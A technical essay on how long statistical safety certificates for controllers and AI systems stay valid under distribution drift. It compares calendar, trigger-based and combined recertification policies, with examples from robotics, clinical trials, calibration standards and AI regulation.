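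Research on learning from changing data finds the same relationship between drift, accuracy and complexity. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) considers a learner that predicts labels while the rule behind them changes by at most Δ from one case to the next. It cites a proof that the learner can keep its error below ε if Δ is at most a constant times ε²/d, where d measures the complexity of the possible rules. For some common types of rule, including linear ones, an earlier lower bound shows that no method succeeds if Δ exceeds a larger constant times ε²/d. The controller's drift per case is v/r, so the minimum rate is again proportional to vd/ε². The constants in the two results are far apart, so they support the scaling but not the figure of 142.

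### What the theorems cover

If the operators collect a sample quickly and drift occurs only afterwards, the lifetime calculation is fully proved for both kinds of certificate. The scenario theorem or the held-out test applies to the distribution at the time of sampling, and the total variation distance bounds the effect of later drift. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (2024) gives a general form of this step for scenario programs. It keeps the binomial tail but evaluates it at a smaller ε to allow for a bounded difference between the sampled and actual distributions.

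When conditions change during sampling, the cases no longer share a distribution. A held-out test copes with this easily. Suppose the violation probability of a fixed design will be above ε_max when its certificate runs out. For a case that will be a_i months old by then, the probability of a violation was more than ε_max − v·a_i. If the cases are independent, the chance that the design passed all of them is less than the product of the factors

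1 − (ε_max − v·a_i),

where a case contributes nothing once v·a_i exceeds ε_max. Each case now counts at its own age, which is much better than treating them all as the oldest.

For a fixed controller that never fails, 23 cases a month are enough for a monthly certificate. The operators use the last nine months of data, or 207 cases. When the certificate expires, these cases count on average as tests at a limit of 4.5%, and 0.955^207 is below the monthly error level of 0.0083%. Below about 18 cases a month, even a perfect record cannot support a certificate on the day of issue, because a controller that had drifted to just over 10% would produce such a record too often. These low case rates apply only while the design stays the same, because a redesigned controller has to start a new record.

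Yan, Parise and Bitar (2022), in *Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments*, prove a more general result for a finite list of designs, with some failures allowed. They measure drift by the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance the cases must move to turn one distribution into another. A small movement can push many cases across a constraint's boundary, so they require a design to satisfy the constraint at every point within a radius R of each sampled case. If the distributions are at most ρ apart, the case counts as a test at the limit ε − ρ/R.

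They suggest giving older cases larger radii, in proportion to the possible drift. The required number of cases then doesn't depend on the drift rate, but the designs have to satisfy stricter constraints and may perform worse. Their closed-form sample size is also larger than necessary. If the drift term uses half of a 10% limit, the formula requires 1,557 cases to certify one design at the controller's error level of 0.042% with no failures, while their more exact expression requires only 152.

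A scenario program needs a further theorem, because the proof of the binomial tail relies on all N cases having the same distribution. Shukla, Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Chance Constrained Optimization in Dynamic Environment*, prove one for convex programs by adding the same safety radius around each case. Counting the cases that determine the design, as in the classical proof, they bound the probability of a wrong certificate by

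C(N, d) · (1 − ε + ρ/R)^(N − d),

where R is the smallest radius. (The paper prints N + 1 − d as the exponent, although only N − d cases remain. Its final simplification is above 1 for any realistic sample, so only this earlier form is useful.)

The same argument works for drift in total variation, without a safety radius. The last factor becomes the product of the held-out test's factors over the N − d remaining cases. Even without drift, this bound is weaker than the classical theorem and needs 1,259 cases where the binomial tail needs 474. It still proves that a schedule exists at 200 cases a month. If the operators compute a new design every month from the latest 1,000 cases, the chance that the design exceeds 10% at any time before the next one replaces it is at most about 4 in a million, below the 83 in a million that the equal split allows. With fewer than roughly 160 cases a month,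 the bound cannot support monthly certificates.

### A robot that checks whether its certificates still apply

The robot of Trakas and colleagues manages expiry automatically. It keeps a safety margin because its model of its own motion is imperfect, and a smaller margin lets it move faster. The relevant risk is the chance that the model error in the next step exceeds the margin. Seven candidate margins, from 30% to 90% of a large fallback margin, go through betting tests while the robot drives. The controller works as follows:

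1. It starts a new test of all seven margins at fixed intervals, for example every 50 control steps, and lets unfinished tests continue.
2. The r-th test gets a share of the error budget from the logarithmic spending schedule. One share covers all seven margins, because evidence that a margin is large enough also supports every larger one.
3. At every step, the controller calculates how much the risk could have risen since each certificate's test. The calculation includes changes in the robot's position and speed, changes in its steering and acceleration, and drift in the disturbances that push it off course.
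4. It uses the smallest margin that has a certificate whose possible rise fits within the allowance. If there is none, it uses the fallback margin.

Because a certificate doesn't record when during its test the risk was low enough, the controller has to assume the least favourable moment. An expired certificate stays on file and can become usable again, for instance if the robot returns to a place like the test site.

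The deployment theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the margin in use is within the limit at every step of the run, where δ is the total error budget. By the union bound, all certificates are correct with at least that probability. For each correct certificate, the certified risk plus the largest possible rise is within the limit. The theorem also assumes that the fallback margin is always safe and that the calculated rise is never too small.

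The maze experiment, with its 30% risk limit and 20% error budget, compared four ways of calculating this rise. The margins in the table are averages, as a fraction of the fallback margin:

| How the controller bounds the rise in risk | Margin, certifying at 25% | Trip time | Steps that broke the safety condition | Margin, certifying at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same constants for all margins | 0.97 | 54.4 s | 0.1% | 0.82 |
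| Adjusted for the shape of nearby obstacles | 0.97 | 54.3 s | 0.2% | 0.82 |
| Based on the distance to obstacles | 0.62 | 51.9 s | 4.8% | 0.62 |
| Both refinements and a tighter drift term | 0.52 | 51.3 s | 7.4% | 0.61 |

At the 25% setting, better bounds cut the average margin almost in half with the same error budget. The crudest bound counts every change in the robot's position, so moving 4.2 metres from where a test began in the 9-by-9-metre maze can use up the whole allowance of 5 percentage points. The third method counts only changes in the robot's distance to the nearest obstacle, which often stays similar as the robot drives.

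Drift alone could add 0.05 percentage points every 0.2-second step, so under the first three methods a certificate lasts at most 20 seconds from the start of its test. The fourth method relies on the disturbances having random directions. When the margin is half the size of the fallback, at most a third of directions can cause an error larger than the margin, so drift uses up the allowance at most a third as fast.

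Certifying at 20% instead of 25% doubles the allowance for drift but makes certificates harder to obtain. This helped the crudest method, whose margin fell from 0.97 to 0.82, and hurt the best one, whose margin rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The robot's best split between sampling and drift depends on how quickly its certificates lose value, whereas in the controller's calculation half of the limit is nearly optimal at any constant drift rate.

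None of the certified methods exceeded the 30% limit in any of their trips, and at most 2.5% of trips contained a wrong certificate. The smaller margins led to more violations of the safety condition, which the limit allows. In a second environment, a corridor with cones, the best method reduced the average margin to 0.50, compared with 0.79 for the crudest.

### Where a drift rate could come from

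Trakas and colleagues knew the drift rate because they wrote the simulation. For real systems, they suggest deriving it from a limit on how fast the probability density of the disturbances can change. If the density changes by at most B per step and the disturbances stay within a region of volume W, the drift per step is at most BW/2. An engineer might get such a limit from the physics of the system, such as how fast a sensor degrades. Yan and colleagues also list sudden hardware faults, changing environmental conditions and shifts in user behaviour as sources of drift, and a limit is harder to justify for these.

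The drift rate is hard to estimate from data. Suppose gusts or storms make up about 30% of the controller's cases and the operators compare two consecutive months with 200 cases each. The difference between the two shares has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, but the drift is only one point. To reduce the error to half a point, they would need 16,800 cases in each month, about as many as the whole ten-year schedule uses. Samples taken a year apart give an average monthly rate with a standard error of about 0.4 points, but a month of rapid change may not show up in that average.

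Total variation distance is also too broad to estimate directly, because it covers every possible event. If the cases are continuous measurements, two samples almost never contain the same value, so the distance between the samples is 1 even when the underlying distribution hasn't changed. *Discrepancy* compares two distributions only through the errors of the models under consideration, and *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (2012) argues that it is the natural measure for drifting data. The controller's operators could similarly limit v to the rise in the violation probability of designs they might use.

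Some learning methods don't need to know the drift rate. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) notes that most earlier work either assumed the drift was known or needed several samples from each distribution. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) compares the most recent cases with a window twice as long. If the two differ by more than sampling error can explain, conditions must have changed, and the algorithm stops extending the window. Hanneke and colleagues use the longest recent window on which some rule still makes few mistakes.

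These methods could help the operators decide how much old data to use, but they can't determine how long the resulting certificate will last, because that depends on future drift. Every expiry date therefore relies on an assumption about future drift, even if the operators have measured past drift well.

### When the assumed rate is wrong

Overestimating the drift rate v proportionally increases the number of cases the operators collect. If they assume 2 points a month and the true rate is 1, they issue 48 certificates instead of 24 and collect about twice as many cases as they need.

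Underestimating the drift rate invalidates the guarantee. If the true rate is 2 points a month, a certificate at 5% guarantees the 10% limit for only 2.5 months, and the violation probability could reach 15% by the end of the planned five months. The 1% error budget doesn't cover a wrong drift rate. Small underestimates may do no harm, though. A design computed from 711 cases has an average violation probability of at most 1.4%, so a drift of 1.5 points a month would typically take it to about 9% after five months. That is still under the limit, but the operators would be relying on luck and on slack in the bound.

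Trakas and colleagues tested the effect of too small a bound by scaling down the calculated rise in risk, using the third method and certificates at 20%. With a quarter of the correct value, the robot stayed within the 30% limit on all 200 trips in each environment. When the controller ignored the rise, the robot exceeded the limit on 5.5% of trips in the maze and 16% in the corridor. When disturbances drifted up to ten times faster, ignoring the rise led to failures on 12% and 20% of trips, and using a quarter of the correct value led to failures on 1.5%. The theorem doesn't apply when the bound is too small, although most of these results look acceptable because it allows failures on up to 20% of trips. With the full bound at the faster drift, the robot used its fallback margin almost all the time, so the guarantee held but brought no benefit.

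A steady rate also doesn't allow for sudden jumps. Yan and colleagues replace it with a *variation budget*, which gives the largest possible change over any number of periods and can include both drift and jumps. Suppose the controller's conditions could jump by 2 percentage points once during a certificate's life, while also drifting by 1 point a month. A certificate at 5% then lasts three months instead of five. The best approach is to set aside 2 points for the jump and split the remaining 8 equally between the certificate's level and drift. Certificates at 4% then last four months, and the ten-year total rises from 17,000 cases to about 27,000. Larger jumps would still break the guarantee, unless a monitor detects them and triggers an early recertification.

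## Fixed calendar, drift trigger or both

Operators have to decide when to recertify, but the five-month lifetime of the controller's certificates depends on a drift rate they rarely know. They can follow a *calendar* of dates fixed in advance, or use a *trigger* and recertify only when a monitor reports a change. A *combined rule* sets a maximum age for each certificate but allows earlier recertification if the monitor raises an alarm. These policies differ in how much data and error budget they use, how long a bad controller can stay in service (the exposure), and how easily an outsider can check them.

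### Two years under each policy

Suppose the controller has a true violation probability of 2%, about the average for designs computed from 474 cases. Nothing changes in the first year. After 16 months a new kind of obstacle appears, and the violation probability jumps to 15%.

Under the fixed calendar, the operators issue a certificate every five months from month 0 and split the 1% equally among 24 certificates. Under the drift trigger, they use the telescoping schedule because they don't know in advance how many alarms there will be. Their monitor counts violations among the 100 cases the controller handles each month and raises an alarm if there are eight or more.

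Under the combined rule, they recertify after an alarm or after five months, whichever comes first. They split 0.9% equally among 24 scheduled certificates and reserve 0.1% for alarms, which they divide according to the telescoping schedule. Each alarm restarts the five-month clock, so ten years contain at most 24 scheduled certificates.

| Over the two years | Calendar | Trigger | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
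| Certificates issued | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cases sampled | 2,370 | 826 | 2,853 |
| Error budget used | 0.21% | 0.67% | 0.24% |
| Greatest age of a certificate in use | 5 months | 17 months | 5 months |
| Time above the 10% limit before recertification starts | 4 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Expected violations in that time | 60 | 15 | 15 |

In the quiet year, the calendar requires 948 cases for two recertifications that the controller didn't need. The abrupt change then comes one month after a scheduled date, so the operators don't respond for four months. For a change at a random time, the average wait is two and a half months. With a monthly calendar, the operators would respond as fast as with the trigger, but they would need 12,504 cases over the two years.

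The trigger needs the fewest cases, and the monitor has a 99% chance of catching the jump at the end of the first month. The trigger's two certificates use two thirds of the budget because the telescoping schedule gives larger shares to earlier certificates. But the first certificate stays in use for 17 months. If conditions can drift by a percentage point a month, that certificate stops proving the 10% limit after month 5, and for the next year the operators' only evidence that the limit holds is that the monitor hasn't raised an alarm.

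The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a certificate is valid. A controller that violates its constraints in exactly 10% of cases produces seven or fewer violations in about one month out of five. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) makes the same point about a different kind of certificate, a learned function meant to prove that a system stays out of unsafe states. Its monitor rarely raises an alarm while such a certificate is valid, but a low alarm rate doesn't establish validity.

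The combined rule uses about 480 more cases than the calendar over these two years, but the operators respond to the jump three months earlier and no certificate is more than five months old. Setting the maximum age still requires a judgement about drift, though a wrong judgement matters less when a monitor can catch the larger errors.

### What a false alarm costs

The lifetime guarantee limits wrong certificates, so a false alarm doesn't break it and the monitor needs no share of the 1%. But each alarm leads to another certification attempt, which does use a share.

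The number of false alarms depends on how good the controller is. If its violation probability is 2%, the operators should expect the monthly count to reach eight, and so cause a false alarm, only 0.1 times in ten years. At exactly 5%, which the certificate allows, the count reaches eight in 13% of months, or about 15 times in ten years. Under the combined rule, the first alarm requires a sample of 468 cases, the second 501 and the fifteenth about 605. The fifteen samples could total 8,400 cases, although each alarm also postpones the next scheduled certificate.

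For operators who can't collect more than 477 cases per certificate, the telescoping reserve covers only the first alarm. Dividing the reserve equally among ten alarms would require 516 cases for each and leave nothing for an eleventh.

A monitor that tests against the certified rate of 5%, instead of the controller's usual 2%, raises fewer false alarms but detects changes more slowly. With the best stake, a betting monitor with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm needs about 66 cases to detect a jump to 15%, but about 1,220 cases, or a year of service, to detect a jump to 7%. The slower response may be acceptable because 7% is still within the tolerated limit.

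The choice of what to monitor also matters. Dubey and Huo compared their monitor, which bets on misses, with one that looks for any change in the distribution of scores. When they changed the scores without changing any misses, the second monitor raised an alarm in up to 97% of streams and theirs did in 0.3%. They also tested two classical change detectors with thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate over 5,000 questions. Over 20,000 questions, the rate rose to between 19% and 27%. Operators who tune a detector on one year of data and leave it running for ten should expect many more false alarms than they planned for.

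After an alarm, a system can switch to a setting certified in advance instead of computing a new certificate right away. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that choose among fixed options and abstain when they are unsure. It certifies two abstention thresholds in advance, one on ordinary data and one on data from other tasks, and the system uses the stricter of the two after an alarm. A false alarm then means fewer answers but uses none of the error budget. The controller's operators could certify a slower mode in the same way and use it while they collect a new sample. However, neither certificate covers conditions that nobody sampled, and Saeed and colleagues claim no guarantee for those.

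### Late and missed alarms

If the monitor misses a change, an expired certificate stays in use. deVadoss simulated this in 2,000 streams of 2,000 tasks each. Halfway through each stream, the system's failure rate rose from 2% to either 8% or 20%. When the monitor raised an alarm, a fallback that failed 1% of the time took over the remaining tasks.

| Failure rate after the change | Streams with an alarm | Mean delay | Failures without a monitor | Failures with a monitor |
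|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | 55 tasks | 219.9 | 40.6 |
| 8% | 45% | 490 tasks | 100.2 | 84.1 |

At the controller's 100 cases a month, 55 tasks take about two and a half weeks and 490 take almost five months. In more than half of the streams with the smaller change, the monitor raised no alarm in all 1,000 remaining tasks, which would take ten months. Evidence against the system builds up slowly because a rate of 8% is only three percentage points above the 5% threshold that deVadoss uses throughout.

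The study also weighs the failures prevented by withdrawing a system against the loss from using the fallback. Each task the fallback handles adds a loss of f, where one failure is a loss of 1. Withdrawal reduces the total loss only if f is less than the difference between the two failure rates, which is 0.19 after the large change and 0.07 after the small one. At f = 0.20, the monitored arrangement had 179 fewer failures after the large change but a higher total loss, 229.4 against 219.9. The calculation takes the loss from a failure as given, so it is a weaker guide where a failure can injure someone.

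Priye and colleagues found even slower detection in their request-routing software. They turned a small fraction of the system's confident correct answers into errors without changing the mix of requests. The monitor labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 points. When 2.5% of those answers were turned into errors, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If each probe is a labelled request, the service would have handled 40,000 requests by then.

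Recertifying with fresh labels from the new conditions didn't always restore service either. When the fraction was 5%, the software met its precision target again but acted on only about half of the requests. At 10%, no repetition produced a certificate, so an alarm can lead to a refusal.

No single detector catches every kind of change. In experiments by Saeed and colleagues, detectors based on the model's confidence or its internal representation of the input missed changes in how often each answer was the correct one. A simple test that needs no labels caught 95% to 99% of these changes by comparing how often the model predicted each answer in a 50-item window with the usual frequencies. But nothing computed from the inputs alone could catch the change that Priye and colleagues made, because the inputs stayed the same.

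The controller is easy to monitor because its limit is high and its violations are visible in service. If its violation probability rose from 2% by one percentage point a month, the monthly count would almost always raise an alarm in time. The chance of no alarm by the end of the month in which the probability reached 10% is about 1%. With a limit of 0.04%, as in the earlier calculation for avoiding any violation, the count would be useless. Even at 0.2%, five times that limit, the controller would break its constraints only once in five months on average, so a fixed calendar would be the main protection.

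When service data don't reveal failures, the operators can run small regular checks. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) does this for a group of agents that work together to find the best of several options. The agents keep using the option they last certified, test all the options briefly at fixed intervals, and run a full comparison only if a brief test looks suspicious. The delay between a change and the first suspicious test is at most the interval plus the length of one test. Testing the controller on 50 extra cases a month would add 6,000 cases over ten years, about half as many as the scheduled certificates need.

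### Restarting after a notice of change

When a change is announced, such as a sensor replacement, a supplier's model update or a database edit, operators can recertify without waiting for failures.

Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, build a method on such notices. A language-model agent that has worked out an answer in several steps can store the result and reuse it in one step, which is faster but gives wrong answers once the underlying facts change. Their method works as follows:

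1. The agent keeps reasoning step by step, and a verifier checks a sample of its answers and of the stored ones on the same questions.
2. A betting test compares the two. When the wealth of the j-th test reaches one over that test's error level, the agent starts using the stored answers.
3. The j-th test gets the inverse-square share 6/(π²j²) of the budget, so all the tests for one type of question stay within it.
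4. At each notice that the facts have changed, the agent stops using the stored answers and discards the evidence. A new test starts at the next level.
5. Between notices, a detector watches for failures and retires stored answers that have gone stale.

With a budget of 5%, there were no false certificates in 5,779 periods between changes, judged only by whether the answers were right. In a comparison without restarts, evidence from stored answers that had once been good carried over past a change and led to 11 false certificates.

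The guarantee requires a notice of every relevant change, so Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when some notices fail to arrive. The numbers are wrong answers caused by outdated facts, per 10,000 questions:

| Changes announced | Notices only | Notices and detector |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 125 | 13 |
| 50% | 325 | 28 |
| None | 810 | 66 |

The detector removed about nine tenths of these errors, but only because it gave failures much more weight than successes. Many existing systems add a point for each success and subtract one for each failure. If the failure rate rises from 5% to 25%, successes still outnumber failures, so the score keeps improving after the change. The best detector for that change gives one failure as much weight as about seven successes. In a replay of 156 outdated items, two counters that weighted successes and failures equally left about half of the items in service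 at the end, while the better detector left 2%. By the same formula, a detector for a controller whose violation rate rises from 2% to 11% should give one violation as much weight as 18 clean cases.

Dubey and Huo get notices in another way, by comparing a digital fingerprint of each component with the certified one. When a component changed without a new certificate, their monitor alone detected 57% of harmful changes. Checking the fingerprints cut the share of later questions with a miss rate above the allowance from 29.8% to 0.4%. Fingerprints only reveal changes inside the system, so they can't detect outside changes such as a change in the weather.

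Even perfect notices leave gaps, because each new certificate takes time to earn. Zhou and colleagues calculate how large these gaps must be when changes come at random. Applied to the controller, the reasoning is that a certificate is in force only if the last change happened longer ago than it takes to collect a sample. If changes come at an average rate of ν a month, and N cases take N/r months to collect, the share of time covered is

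e^(−νN/r).

At 200 cases a month, collecting a sample of 474 takes 2.4 months. The controller has a valid certificate 82% of the time with one change a year, but only 45% of the time with one every three months. Only faster sampling, smaller samples or rarer changes can raise these figures, so announcing changes sooner has no effect on them.

### Whether results may decide the date

Under a trigger, the data determine when the operators recertify. In clinical trials, this kind of timing can weaken a guarantee.

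DeMets and Lan describe how trial statisticians faced the issue after a study of propranolol in 3,837 heart-attack patients. The monitoring board had planned seven looks at the results and stopped the trial after the sixth, when the test statistic was 2.82 and the threshold was 2.23. Critics pointed out that the board met by the calendar, while the statistical method assumed equal numbers of deaths between meetings. They also asked what would have happened if the board had wanted an extra meeting a month later.

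The Lan and DeMets spending function allows extra looks, but its thresholds are exact only if the timing of the looks doesn't depend on the results, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* states. A board could break this condition by meeting more often when the results approach the threshold. The extra looks would then come when a chance crossing is unusually likely.

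Choosing when to look based on the data usually has little effect on the error level. Lan and DeMets found that the overall error level barely changed for two common spending functions, even when the board more than doubled the frequency of its looks after seeing a strong trend. Proschan and colleagues looked for the worst case and showed that deliberately abusing a spending function can double the error level. But with the most commonly used functions, even the most calculated timing raised it no more than could reasonably happen by accident.

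When a drift alarm prompts operators to recertify the controller, they can draw a fresh sample that contains none of the cases that set off the alarm. By the conditional union bound, the new certificate then keeps its stated error level. A clinical trial lacks this protection because each look at the data includes the patients whose results prompted it. Operators can recertify for any reason, such as a bad month or an upcoming holiday, as long as they fix the error level before each attempt and count every attempt toward the deployment-wide error limit.

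The protection disappears if the cases that prompted the test also count towards it, as they do when data windows overlap. A clean test needs 152 cases. If the operators wait for a month with no violations in its 100 cases and then add only 52 new ones, a controller just over the 5% limit passes 6.9% of the time instead of 0.042%. The same mistake is less dangerous after an alarm because the old cases contain many violations, which make the test harder to pass.

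Timing can also make a correct certificate misleading. Suppose the controller breaks its constraints in 1% of cases in calm weather, 5% in gusts and 30% in storms. With the usual mix of 70% calm weather, 20% gusts and 10% storms, its violation probability is 4.7%. In a season without storms, with 80% calm weather and 20% gusts, it is 1.8%. Operators who choose their dates can always sample in that season, and every certificate will be correct for the conditions it covers. A fixed calendar makes this harder, but a yearly date that always falls in the season without storms gives the same misleading result.

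### What an auditor can check

A calendar is the easiest policy to audit. The auditor needs a list of 24 dates and error levels, and a missing certificate is obvious. Under a trigger, a gap of 17 months might mean that nothing happened, the monitor failed, or someone ignored an alarm. To tell these apart, the auditor needs the alarm rule, the data it used, and a record of every alarm and recertification attempt. With the combined rule, the auditor can check the maximum certificate age without trusting the monitor, and needs the alarm records only to confirm that the operators responded and stayed within the reserve.

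Drug regulators ask for similar records. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, the international guideline E20 on adaptive trials tells sponsors to report the actual number and timing of interim analyses.

deVadoss gives a legal reason for fixed expiry dates. If a regulation requires a certificate with a stated expiry, anyone who keeps operating after that date has broken a specific duty, and a court doesn't have to decide whether the delay was reasonable. The same applies to an operator who ignores an alarm when the filed rules require withdrawal.

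### Intervals in law and industry

Existing rules contain versions of all three policies. The EU AI Act combines a time limit with a trigger. Under Article 44, certificates from outside assessment bodies last at most five years for AI covered by existing EU product-safety law and four years for the other high-risk uses that the Act lists. They can be extended after a reassessment. A substantial modification requires a new assessment sooner. deVadoss writes that the Act's duties after deployment carry no expiry, which is not true of these certificates. However, providers of many high-risk systems assess themselves and have no certificate that could expire. As deVadoss correctly notes, the Act does not specify a confidence level or what share of certified systems may be unacceptable.

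A standard airworthiness certificate in the United States has no fixed term. As deVadoss notes, it stays in force only while the owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules. This makes sense for a machine whose wear is well understood, because inspections and repairs counteract the drift that would otherwise end the certificate. Accelerated drug approval instead depends on later studies, and the regulator can withdraw it if they fail to confirm the benefit.

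Laboratories have long had to decide how often to recalibrate instruments that drift at unknown rates. The current international guidance is OIML and ILAC's *Guidelines for the determination of recalibration intervals of measuring equipment* (2022), from the organisations for legal metrology and laboratory accreditation. An earlier edition from OIML lists several ways to review an interval:

- **Staircase:** the laboratory lengthens the interval after a successful calibration and shortens it after a failed one.
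- **Control chart:** it plots repeated measurements and looks for drift.
- **In-use time:** it counts hours of use instead of calendar time.
- **In-service checking:** it makes simpler checks between full calibrations.

The last of these resembles the combined rule. AASHTO re:source, which works with construction-materials laboratories, notes that a poorly chosen interval can lead to needless calibrations or leave faulty equipment in use, so that the laboratory has to recall its reports. Control charts allow flexible intervals but create more work and make the workload uneven. Laboratories can also borrow an interval from another organisation, but only if its equipment, conditions and tolerance for risk are similar.

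A staircase implies a target success rate for calibrations. If a laboratory lengthens the interval by 5% after each success and cuts it by 60% after each failure, the interval settles where about 95% of calibrations succeed, since 19 increases of 5% roughly cancel one cut of 60%. NIST (2019), the US standards institute, sets explicit targets in its guidance, with 99% reliability for the most important parameters and 95% for those that contribute between 1% and 25% of a measurement's uncertainty.

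These targets are the closest thing to an error budget in any of these rules, but each applies to only one interval. An instrument with 99% reliability in each of 24 independent intervals has a 21% chance of drifting out of tolerance at least once, and at 95% the chance is 71%. The targets also cover only drift between calibrations, whereas the controller's 1% covers certificates that were wrong on the day of issue. An operator who wants to control both kinds of failure needs a separate figure for each.

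Developers of the most capable AI models have also used combined rules. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic explained that it used calendar time because it had no better measure of how much those improvements added. Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these documents. Neither of the versions described here gave a probability that an assessment would be wrong, so they provide no way to calculate how that probability adds up when a model goes through many assessments.
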